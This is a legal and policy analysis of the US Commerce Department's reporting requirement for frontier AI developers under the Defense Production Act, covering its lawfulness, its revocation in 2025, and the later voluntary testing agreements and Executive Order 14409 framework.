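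#### What BIS wanted the information for

BIS said it needed to know whether military suppliers would have access to these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products. It also wanted to prepare in case foreign adversaries or terrorists used such models to develop weapons. The answers would have helped the government decide whether to encourage the development of certain models. Wilson Sonsini took this to mean that government funding might follow.

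#### How many companies, and at what cost

BIS's estimate of 15 companies was the top of a range that started at zero, because BIS could not be sure that any company had yet crossed the thresholds. It noted that the order's computing threshold for models was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year but gave no separate dollar cost for that time. It expected the number of reporting companies to rise as the technology spread, although it could limit the increase by updating the thresholds.

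The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finalized its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed, and an online tracker of regulations still lists the rule as proposed. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only mandatory collection of information from AI developers that BIS is known to have carried out under the order.

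### What developers could still do without permission

The order did not require a license to train or release a model. A developer that had filed its reports could start training without waiting for a reply, and it could release a model even if its own tests showed it was dangerous. Section 4.2 set no minimum safety standard, gave no official the power to delay a release, and did not tie reporting dates to release dates. The proposed rule would not have changed this.

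The reports required by section 4.2 could help the government learn whether a model was safe, but the section did not set a safety standard for companies to meet. Public statements at the time could suggest that it did. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar".

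The order's interim wording does not seem to have required companies to run tests. It required the results of any testing that the company "has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, nevertheless criticized section 4.2 for imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements".

The wording that was to apply after NIST issued its guidance is more ambiguous. It required developers to report the results of a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing", which seems to imply that such testing would take place, but nothing in section 4.2 required developers to do it. Elsewhere, the order described NIST's guidelines as ones that would "enable" developers to conduct red-team tests.

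Section 4.4 of the order also suggests that testing remained voluntary. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These recommendations were to include "requirements for safety evaluations". Biden would have had less reason to ask for them if section 4.2 already required developers to run such tests.

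The reporting duty may still have encouraged testing. A company that reported no results would have revealed that it had not tested for biological or cyber risks, and BIS could have asked why. But section 4.2 did not give government staff access to models to run their own tests. The order told the Department of Energy to build tools and facilities for evaluating AI models, and to consult private laboratories as appropriate, but it did not require any developer to submit a model for evaluation.

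## Was the reporting requirement lawful?

No court ruled on the reporting requirement, so the legal dispute took place in public comments and policy papers. Soon after President Biden signed the order, opponents talked about suing, but nobody had done so by July 2024, according to a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). President Trump revoked the order six months later, before BIS had issued a final rule.

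An executive order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president that power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *The AI Executive Order*. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so most of the objections concern what Congress allowed in section 705.

### Who objected, and who did not

Bullock and colleagues report that Republican elected officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality in its first months. Twenty states, including Utah, Texas and Florida, joined the criticism in a February 2024 comment to NIST.

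After BIS published its proposed rule, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, urged the agency to withdraw it. The foundation argued that BIS was misusing emergency powers, that the reporting would continue indefinitely, and that it would put companies' proprietary information at risk. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the foundation, said the rule expanded oversight into areas where the government "lacks clear authority".

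Two large trade associations objected to how often companies would have to report, but neither disputed that BIS had the power to demand reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones, and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), asked for annual or semi-annual ones. Both thought BIS had underestimated the work. The Chamber said each report would need input from the teams that run a company's computing infrastructure, test its models, forecast customer demand and handle its legal affairs.

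Other comments were about policy. Omaar's (2024) *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, criticized the use of computing thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* called the process well designed. Chaudhry's (2024) *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, asked BIS to go further, with broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips.

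The developers themselves did not object to mandatory reporting, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an October essay for the Institute for Law & AI. In its comments, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI also wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

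Their attitude mattered because probably only a company subject to the rule could have sued. Bullock concluded that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration dropped it. That administration took office less than three months later and dropped it. The developers' cooperation does not settle whether the requirement was lawful, because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and so had little reason to test whether BIS could force them to.

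### Does section 705 allow standing oversight?

A demand under section 705 has to help officials enforce or administer the Act, which can include studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Critics argued that the AI reports would serve none of these purposes.

Mehra (2025) made this case most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center. Mehra concedes that the "broad language" of section 705 would give the president significant discretion. But Congress gave that discretion for carrying out the Act, and Mehra thinks the Act's main purpose is to make critical goods and services available for national defense. Mehra thinks Biden wanted the information mainly to help design future AI regulation.

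One way to test this argument is to ask what officials could do with the information they collect. If a steelmaker admits that it ignored a rated order, they can enforce the order under Title I. If they learn from a survey that too few companies make a rocket part, they can offer loans under Title III. But if a developer reports that its model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, the Act gives officials no express power to set a safety standard or stop the release. The report might help Congress write a new law, but that is different from administering the Act.

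Bullock and colleagues quote an early critic who said that the Act "is about production… not restriction". They reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding or machining. They also cite a 2018 BIS survey of the supply chain for the C-17, an Air Force cargo plane. The survey report has more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity spending, so BIS had already used section 705 to ask about security as well as production capacity.

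BIS explained in the Federal Register that makers of tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that it expected them to need more powerful models to remain competitive. It also said the test results would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industrial base to counteract a dangerous capability. Title III covers such investments.

This explanation fits some of the questions better than others. The size of a computing cluster measures industrial capacity, like the number of machine tools in a factory. Questions about how a developer protects its weights resemble those in the C-17 survey. Tests of whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen are harder to justify as a study of industry, because almost any dangerous product might lead the government to spend money on defenses. That reasoning would also let BIS demand safety tests from every chemical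 company.

Mehra expects judges to look for a clear "nexus", or connection, between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The term comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision about an order President Clinton issued under the government's main procurement law. The case helps critics less than Mehra suggests, because the court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labor law. Still, a judge could use the nexus test to uphold BIS's questions about computing clusters and reject some of its questions about safety.

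#### A study with no end

Bullock and colleagues found the main arguments against the order "legally dubious", but even they thought it unusual to require reports indefinitely. Earlier surveys described an industry at a single point in time. BIS had assessed the American AI sector once before, in 1994.

They also cite President George H.W. Bush, who signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 and said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, and it carries less weight now because Congress expressly authorized industry studies in 2003.

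In the October essay, Bullock argued that nothing in the Act prevents a continuous survey. The essay quotes James Baker, a former federal judge who in 2021 studied how the Act might be used for AI. Baker called section 705 "clearly written" and its authority "strong", but predicted controversy if officials used it to question AI companies.

The Act's opening statement of policy gives some further support. In it, Congress declared that agencies should "continuously assess" whether American industry can meet production needs, both in peacetime and in emergencies. But Congress addressed this instruction to agencies responsible for defense purchases, which mostly excludes Commerce, and listed suppliers, materials and skilled labor as the things to evaluate. The statement shows that Congress saw continuous study as normal, but not that it expected companies to file safety reports every quarter.

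BIS called its plan an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", so a judge would have had to decide whether an assessment with no end date and no planned final report is still an industry study. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They do respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted, so the government would have relied heavily on the words "in his discretion" in section 705, which allows the president to obtain what is "necessary or appropriate".

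### Is a civilian AI model a matter of national defense?

The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, saw little connection between AI and defense. NTU's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* contrasts AI with missile parts and ventilators, and questions whether even the most advanced models could help with biological warfare or hacking. As evidence, it notes that a $5 million prize for a model that performed as well as a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad was still on offer at the time.

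This argument has become weaker since it was made. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model enough to threaten to force the company to supply it.

Mehra does not dispute that AI can matter to national defense, but objects that the order was really about other things, such as bias, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content. Presidents had historically used the Act to relieve shortages or prepare for foreseeable emergencies, but the order did not address a shortage. AI was plentiful, with market revenues of more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order. Mehra thinks presidents of both parties had already stretched the law too far, and cites President Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and President Biden's use of the Act to speed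 up baby formula production.

The first part of this complaint is partly wrong. The passages that Mehra quotes on bias, jobs and labeling come from the order's opening sections, which explain its general aims. The reporting duties in section 4.2 concerned weapons, cyberattacks, the loss of human control, and the security of models and computing clusters. But the wording of section 4.2 gives critics some support. It said that the reports were to ensure safe and reliable AI "including for the national defense", which implies that they had other purposes too. BIS was more careful in its proposed rule, where it tied its reasons for wanting the information to defense suppliers.

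Officials do not have to prove a shortage before conducting an industry study, because one purpose of such a study is to find out whether suppliers will be able to meet defense needs.

The Act's definition of national defense also favors the government. It includes protecting critical infrastructure, which the Act defines to include "cyber-based" systems. Bullock and colleagues add that in 2022 a White House council listed "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" among technologies that could be significant to national security.

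Mehra would allow a similar order with a different justification. Mehra argues that President Trump could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if he identified specific foreign threats and connected the demand to concrete defense needs. Mehra would even let him require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks by adversaries. That would intrude more than Biden's reporting requirement, which did not tell developers how to train their models. Mehra and the Institute for Law & AI therefore disagree more about how closely a president must tie each demand to defense than about whether the Act can cover AI.

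In a 2026 commentary, the Institute for Law & AI argued that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all. A president can cite Biden's order as a precedent, but it is a weak one in court because no judge reviewed it.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that a statute grants a power of vast economic or political importance. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Education Department's power to "waive or modify" certain student loan rules did not allow it to cancel $430 billion of debt.

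Mehra suggested that judges might apply the doctrine to the AI order because compliance could be expensive, especially if it delayed products, and because the subject was politically contested. In 2024, legislators in 45 states had introduced 694 AI-related bills and enacted 80. Mehra acknowledged that courts had usually applied the doctrine to agency regulations and might not extend it to presidential orders.

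#### What the tariff ruling decided

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. The law allows the president to "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump had used it to tax goods from nearly every trading partner, at a rate that reached 145 percent for most Chinese goods.

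The Court struck down the tariffs six to three, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and considered the doctrine unnecessary. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine therefore lacked a majority and, unlike the rest of his opinion, does not bind lower courts.

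The doctrine still has more support than that count suggests. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, four separate opinions in the case embraced it, though in different ways. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps.

#### How the AI reports compare

Roberts gave several reasons for doubting that Congress had given the president the power to set tariffs. The law did not mention tariffs or duties, although Congress uses such words when it delegates that power. Congress had also set limits in other tariff laws, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day time limit. No president had used this law for tariffs in almost half a century. The sums were also enormous, since the government itself predicted that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

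The AI reporting duty looks very different on the first point, because Congress wrote in section 705 that the president may "require such reports". The dispute is over which reports that phrase covers.

The money is also tiny by comparison. At the hourly rate BIS uses for its ordinary surveys, 5,000 hours of work would cost the companies about $289,000 a year in total. Even a hundred times that would be only about $29 million. The smallest definite figure Roberts gave for a case was almost $50 billion, in the dispute over a pandemic ban on evictions. Mehra's concern about delayed products has little basis in the order, since developers did not have to wait for approval.

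Critics have a somewhat stronger argument from history. BIS and its predecessors had run compulsory surveys for decades, but had not used them to impose a standing duty on an industry. Critics could also ask judges to consider the whole power BIS was claiming, not just the AI reports. In the tariff case, Roberts was troubled that the president could tax any product, at any rate, for as long as he liked. If BIS can require permanent reports whenever an industry affects American competitiveness, it could require them from most of the economy. That would be a very broad power, even though it would cover only collecting information.

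The tariff ruling also weakens two possible government replies. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, so the government could not avoid the doctrine merely by calling the Act an emergency law. And he applied the doctrine to a president's own orders, which partly resolves Mehra's uncertainty.

National security might still change how the doctrine applies. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress often gives presidents wide powers there. Gorsuch rejected that exception for tariffs but thought the doctrine might "speak with less force" in such cases, according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Roberts left the general question open. The government could argue that AI reports help it prepare for attacks by foreign adversaries, but the reports would come from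 American companies and cover work done mostly in the United States.

Opponents of AI reporting may not need the major questions doctrine. Kagan's opinion shows that a challenger can defeat a president's reading of an economic statute by arguing from its words and context. Under section 705, opponents would argue that the reports do not help to administer the Act. If that argument failed, they would be unlikely to win on the major questions doctrine.

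### Does a compelled report violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so an AI developer could argue that a mandatory safety report forces it to express views about its own product. Few of the reporting duty's opponents made this argument. Mehra, NTU, the Chamber of Commerce and SIIA did not raise it, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation did not mention it in the public summary of its comment.

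Companies routinely have to give the government facts about their taxes, finances and products, and courts rarely treat this as a free speech problem. Most of the information in the AI reports was also factual, such as the location of a computing cluster or how many times a model completed a hacking test.

Developers have a better argument under *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 appeals court decision. California had required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The businesses had to give these reports to state officials on request but did not have to publish them. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it forced companies to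 give opinions about potential harm.

BIS's questions might have raised a similar problem if they asked for opinions. SIIA wanted BIS to let companies answer some questions with longer explanations, because AI safety practices were still changing. For instance, it thought BIS should ask whether a company had the right safeguards in place and focus less on whether it would "pause" development or deployment. It also warned that outside evaluators are usually in no position to decide whether a model is suitable for release.

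A developer would still have had a harder case than the businesses in California. The state law dealt with material that people read and watch, so its reports could pressure companies to remove lawful speech, whereas BIS wanted to know about weapons, hacking and theft. A court might reject a question that required a developer to predict its model's effect on society and still uphold the demand for test results. BIS would probably have rewritten a few questions in response to this objection, and the rest of the reporting duty could have continued.

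### Do the demands expose trade secrets?

Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the reports would put proprietary information at risk, and NTU called the order a violation of developers' privacy and property rights. The reports would have been valuable to a rival or a foreign spy because they would have described unreleased models, the location of computing clusters and the security measures protecting the model weights.

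BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. SIIA criticized BIS's reliance on email. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message offers little protection if an intruder can read the whole inbox. SIIA recommended an isolated system with strict controls on who could enter it and what they could take out.

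The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would. BIS already treated survey answers as exempt, and the proposed rule applied the same confidentiality protections to the AI reports.

A company generally cannot refuse a lawful demand from the government just because the answer contains a trade secret, but it may have a claim if officials later reveal the secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides, and the Court held that disclosing the data could amount to a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality.

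If BIS published a developer's secrets, the developer could rely on that case, although the government would answer that section 705 has always allowed disclosure when secrecy would harm the national defense. Even if the developer won, it would normally receive money and still have to report. The concern about secrets is therefore a good reason for BIS to ask for less information and store it more safely, as the trade associations wanted, but not for a court to strike down the rule.

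### Did the president bypass Congress or skip required steps?

Americans for Prosperity Foundation saw the order as part of a wider abuse of emergency powers that undermines the separation of powers. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the administration should work with companies instead of compelling them. NTU asked Congress to define the Act's uses more narrowly and to require congressional approval for new interpretations of the law.

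Bullock and colleagues reply that section 705 does not require a national emergency. Congress could have included that condition and did not. NTU's proposal that Congress approve each new interpretation of the Act also suggests a weakness in the legal case. NTU would not have needed to ask for that rule if the Act already contained it.

NTU also warned that the order would create a "backdoor licensing regime" and make the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI. A licensing system would raise serious doubts about the president's authority, but the order did not let officials approve or block a model.

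Mehra cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The case confirms that judges do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. But Truman did not rely on a statute that allowed the seizure, while Biden relied on section 705, which lets the president demand information. The complaint that Biden bypassed Congress therefore depends on the argument that section 705 did not cover his order.

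The procedural objections are stronger on their own, although critics gave them less attention. The January 2024 survey is more open to challenge than BIS's other action. BIS sent it without first issuing an AI regulation, which Section 705 allows, but the survey still needed a valid OMB control number.

BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under its generic OMB clearance, which covers surveys made up mostly of standard business questions. An AI safety report would consist mainly of nonstandard questions. If BIS used the same clearance for the January survey, a company could have argued that OMB had never approved a survey of this kind, and that the government could not punish the company for refusing to answer. BIS could have fixed the problem by seeking separate approval.

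BIS published a proposal for the quarterly reports and allowed 30 days for comments, the minimum under the Act, which largely answers the charge that it skipped required steps. But an official must define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry before using section 705, and BIS proposed questions that "may not be limited to" the topics it listed. Bullock welcomed this as a flexible way to gather information. A company facing an unexpected question could have argued that BIS had not defined the inquiry's scope.

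### Which objections were strongest?

The objections differ in how well they apply to the single survey of January 2024 and to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed later. The table lists the strongest objections first.

| Objection | One-time survey | Quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|
| The reports do not serve the purposes of section 705 | Weak, except for some safety questions | Moderate, and stronger against open-ended safety questions |
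| BIS did not follow required procedures | Moderate, but easy to fix | Weak, apart from the undefined scope |
| The reports compel speech | Weak | Weak to moderate, depending on the questions |
| The major questions doctrine requires clearer words | Very weak | Weak |
| Civilian AI is not national defense | Weak | Weak |
| The reports expose trade secrets | Very weak | Very weak |

The argument about section 705's purposes comes first because it relies on a limit that Congress wrote into the section, and because a court could accept it without making new law. The problem would also be hard for BIS to fix, since the agency can correct a missing approval or rewrite a question but cannot add a purpose to the Act. Even so, the government would probably have won on most of the information it wanted, including the reports on computing clusters and security.

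The procedural objection is stronger than the free speech objection because a company could raise it without persuading a court to extend the First Amendment to a new kind of report. The major questions objection is weak because Congress expressly authorized compulsory reports and this duty would have cost so little. It would be stronger if BIS tried to impose similar duties on much of the economy.

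The January 2024 survey had a stronger legal basis than the quarterly reports because it resembled the industry studies BIS had conducted for decades. Congress knew of these studies when it confirmed the power to conduct them in 2003. The quarterly rule would have turned an occasional study into a permanent duty, and BIS could have changed the questions as the technology developed.

BIS could have reduced this risk by sending AI developers a new survey each year, with a defined scope and a final report. Companies would then have reported about as often as the Chamber of Commerce wanted. BIS would have learned about some training runs later, but the surveys would have been much easier to defend in court.

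## Why was the requirement revoked in 2025, and what replaced it?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with a long list of measures on unrelated subjects. Trump later counted 78 rescinded orders and memoranda in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

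In the opening of Order 14148, Trump accused the previous administration of "illegal, and radical practices" and complained about diversity programs and border policy. He gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order and did not argue that section 705 failed to authorize the reports.

He explained himself a little more three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. He wrote that the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead. The order told officials to write an AI action plan, and to review policies made under Biden's order and suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new approach, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

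Trump also revoked the requirement because of the burden on industry. He had campaigned on repealing a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as Adam Conner recalls in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner runs technology policy.

Neither reason fits the reporting duty well. The reports did not concern ideology, and the leading developers, who would have borne most of the burden, had not opposed mandatory reporting. Trump's complaints apply better to other parts of Biden's order, such as its passages on bias, but he revoked all of it.

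### What ended and what survived

The revocation removed the president's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports. It left in place Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can amend, as well as President Obama's delegation of the Section 705 authority to the agencies and BIS's survey regulations. A later president could therefore order new AI reports on the same legal basis, as long as the Act remains in force. BIS could also send AI developers another one-time survey without a new presidential order, although that would be hard to reconcile with Trump's January 2025 policy.

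Trump reported the revocation to Congress on March 17, 2025. His letter, *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Biden had used for the separate plan to collect information on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have published a notice withdrawing its 2024 proposed rule on quarterly reports, and its announcement of the proposal was still online in September 2026. Companies do not have to comply with a proposed rule.

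A future administration that wanted to finish the rule would have a lot to rewrite. In *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the law firm Steptoe described the proposal as resting mainly on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, and only the Act is left. The thresholds also predate today's much larger models. If BIS changed the rule substantially, it would probably have to ask for comments again.

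Trump's orders did not require BIS to return or destroy the answers that companies gave in the January 2024 survey, and BIS has since given no public account of what happened to them. The confidentiality rules and their exceptions still apply, because they come from section 705 and BIS's regulations, not from Biden's order. The answers are probably of little use now, since they describe the models and computing clusters of early 2024.

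### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024, the Biden administration also announced voluntary agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after their public release. These agreements did not depend on Executive Order 14110's reporting duty, and they survived the order's revocation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now handles them, has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

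CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards might hide. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

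Biden's reporting requirement did not give the government such access, and section 705 is weak authority for demanding it. If a developer cooperates, a voluntary agreement can therefore give the government more access than the requirement did.

The agreements have gaps, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier company. Later additions brought the total to five companies, not including Meta. The public also has little way to follow what happens under the agreements. The Commerce Department removed a web page about the May agreements without explanation, according to a Reuters story in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

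Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Officials began working on a broader arrangement for such models, and Trump scheduled a ceremony in May to sign an executive order on it. He postponed the ceremony a few hours before it started, according to The Washington Times (2026), and signed a revised order less than two weeks later. The draft had asked for access to models 90 days before release, which he cut to 30 days in the final version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

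### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, mostly concerns defending government and private computer systems against attack. Section 3, which deals with AI developers, gave officials 60 days to create a test for deciding which models matter and a voluntary framework for seeing those models early.

#### Which models it covers

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines only as having advanced cyber capabilities. Officials were to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure those capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying agency, decides whether a model crosses that threshold, in consultation with White House and cybersecurity officials.

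Biden's interim threshold was based on the computing power used in training, so a developer could calculate for itself whether it had to report. Under Trump's order, a developer has to ask the government, whose officials share their assessments "as appropriate".

The new test could catch a small model with unusual hacking skill, which a computing threshold would miss. But it doesn't cover other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in federal policy, from making AI systems safe toward protecting computer systems and the models themselves from attack.

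#### What developers can do under it

The framework was to let developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. These partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or utilities, which would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

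The access period lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on September 1, government testers could start as early as August 2.

Government access would be subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants may still face more probing questions about how they designed and trained a model. It also warns that a federal collection of sensitive model details could attract hackers.

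#### What the denial of licensing power covers

Trump wrote in section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this as part of the administration's general preference for voluntary cooperation over regulation.

The denial limits only what officials can do under section 3 of the order, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers Congress has given them in other laws. The denial also does not mention compulsory reports, so it would not stop BIS from using section 705 to survey AI developers. Because the order creates no rights enforceable in court, a developer could not sue the government merely for breaking the promise in section 3(c).

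The order does not penalize developers that decline to participate. The Congressional Research Service therefore warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, and suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing before release.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* argues that the order, though formally voluntary, exceeds any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. This is hard to accept because Biden's order imposed a duty on developers and allowed the government to punish refusal. The claim makes more sense if it refers to how closely the government would examine an unreleased model.

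### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said on August 3, 2026 that the framework was complete and had met its deadline, but the administration did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official confirmed that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

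Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended, or heard about, a White House meeting on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (its developer does not release the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", so it may cover more than the hacking abilities named in the order.

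#### Who takes part

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Participants include those three, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Some smaller companies also attended the August meeting (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), and those present agreed to the arrangement (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The government has not published a list of participants. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

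Companies that did not attend have to guess at the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners are, or whether foreign governments can be among them.

#### What they share

Participants share the model itself. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and employees have limited access.

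Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean that a developer's staff might have to stop or reduce their use of a model while the government examines it. That would hurt developers, because they use their unreleased models in their own work.

The 2026 arrangement would also restrict developers only briefly. The access period depends on a planned release, so a developer that kept a powerful model for internal use might never have a reason to submit it. Biden's requirement did not depend on a release and would have given the government months of notice. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2026 arrangement gives the government a much closer look at one almost finished product.

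#### The exception for open models

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Open models cannot be recalled, so reviewing them before release would arguably be more useful than reviewing closed ones. Nolan observes that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American framework would have had little influence on those companies anyway.

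American developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House also left most of these developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

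### Is the arrangement really voluntary?

Conner calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", meaning that developers need the government's permission in practice even though no law requires it. He made this argument for the Center for American Progress in August. In October, when the framework was still secret, he asked in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

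His main evidence is from June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models ten days after Trump signed the order. The controls forced the company to withdraw the models from public use. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. It told officials about its plans and the model's abilities, and agreed to their request to start with a small group of partners. On June 26 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration reportedly approved a wider release on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The government's request had delayed the wider release by 13 days.

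Conner thinks no official had to threaten OpenAI, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic over its contract earlier in the year. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the president having this power without public rules or court review. A president could approve a friendly company's model quickly and hold back its competitor's, and nobody outside would know why.

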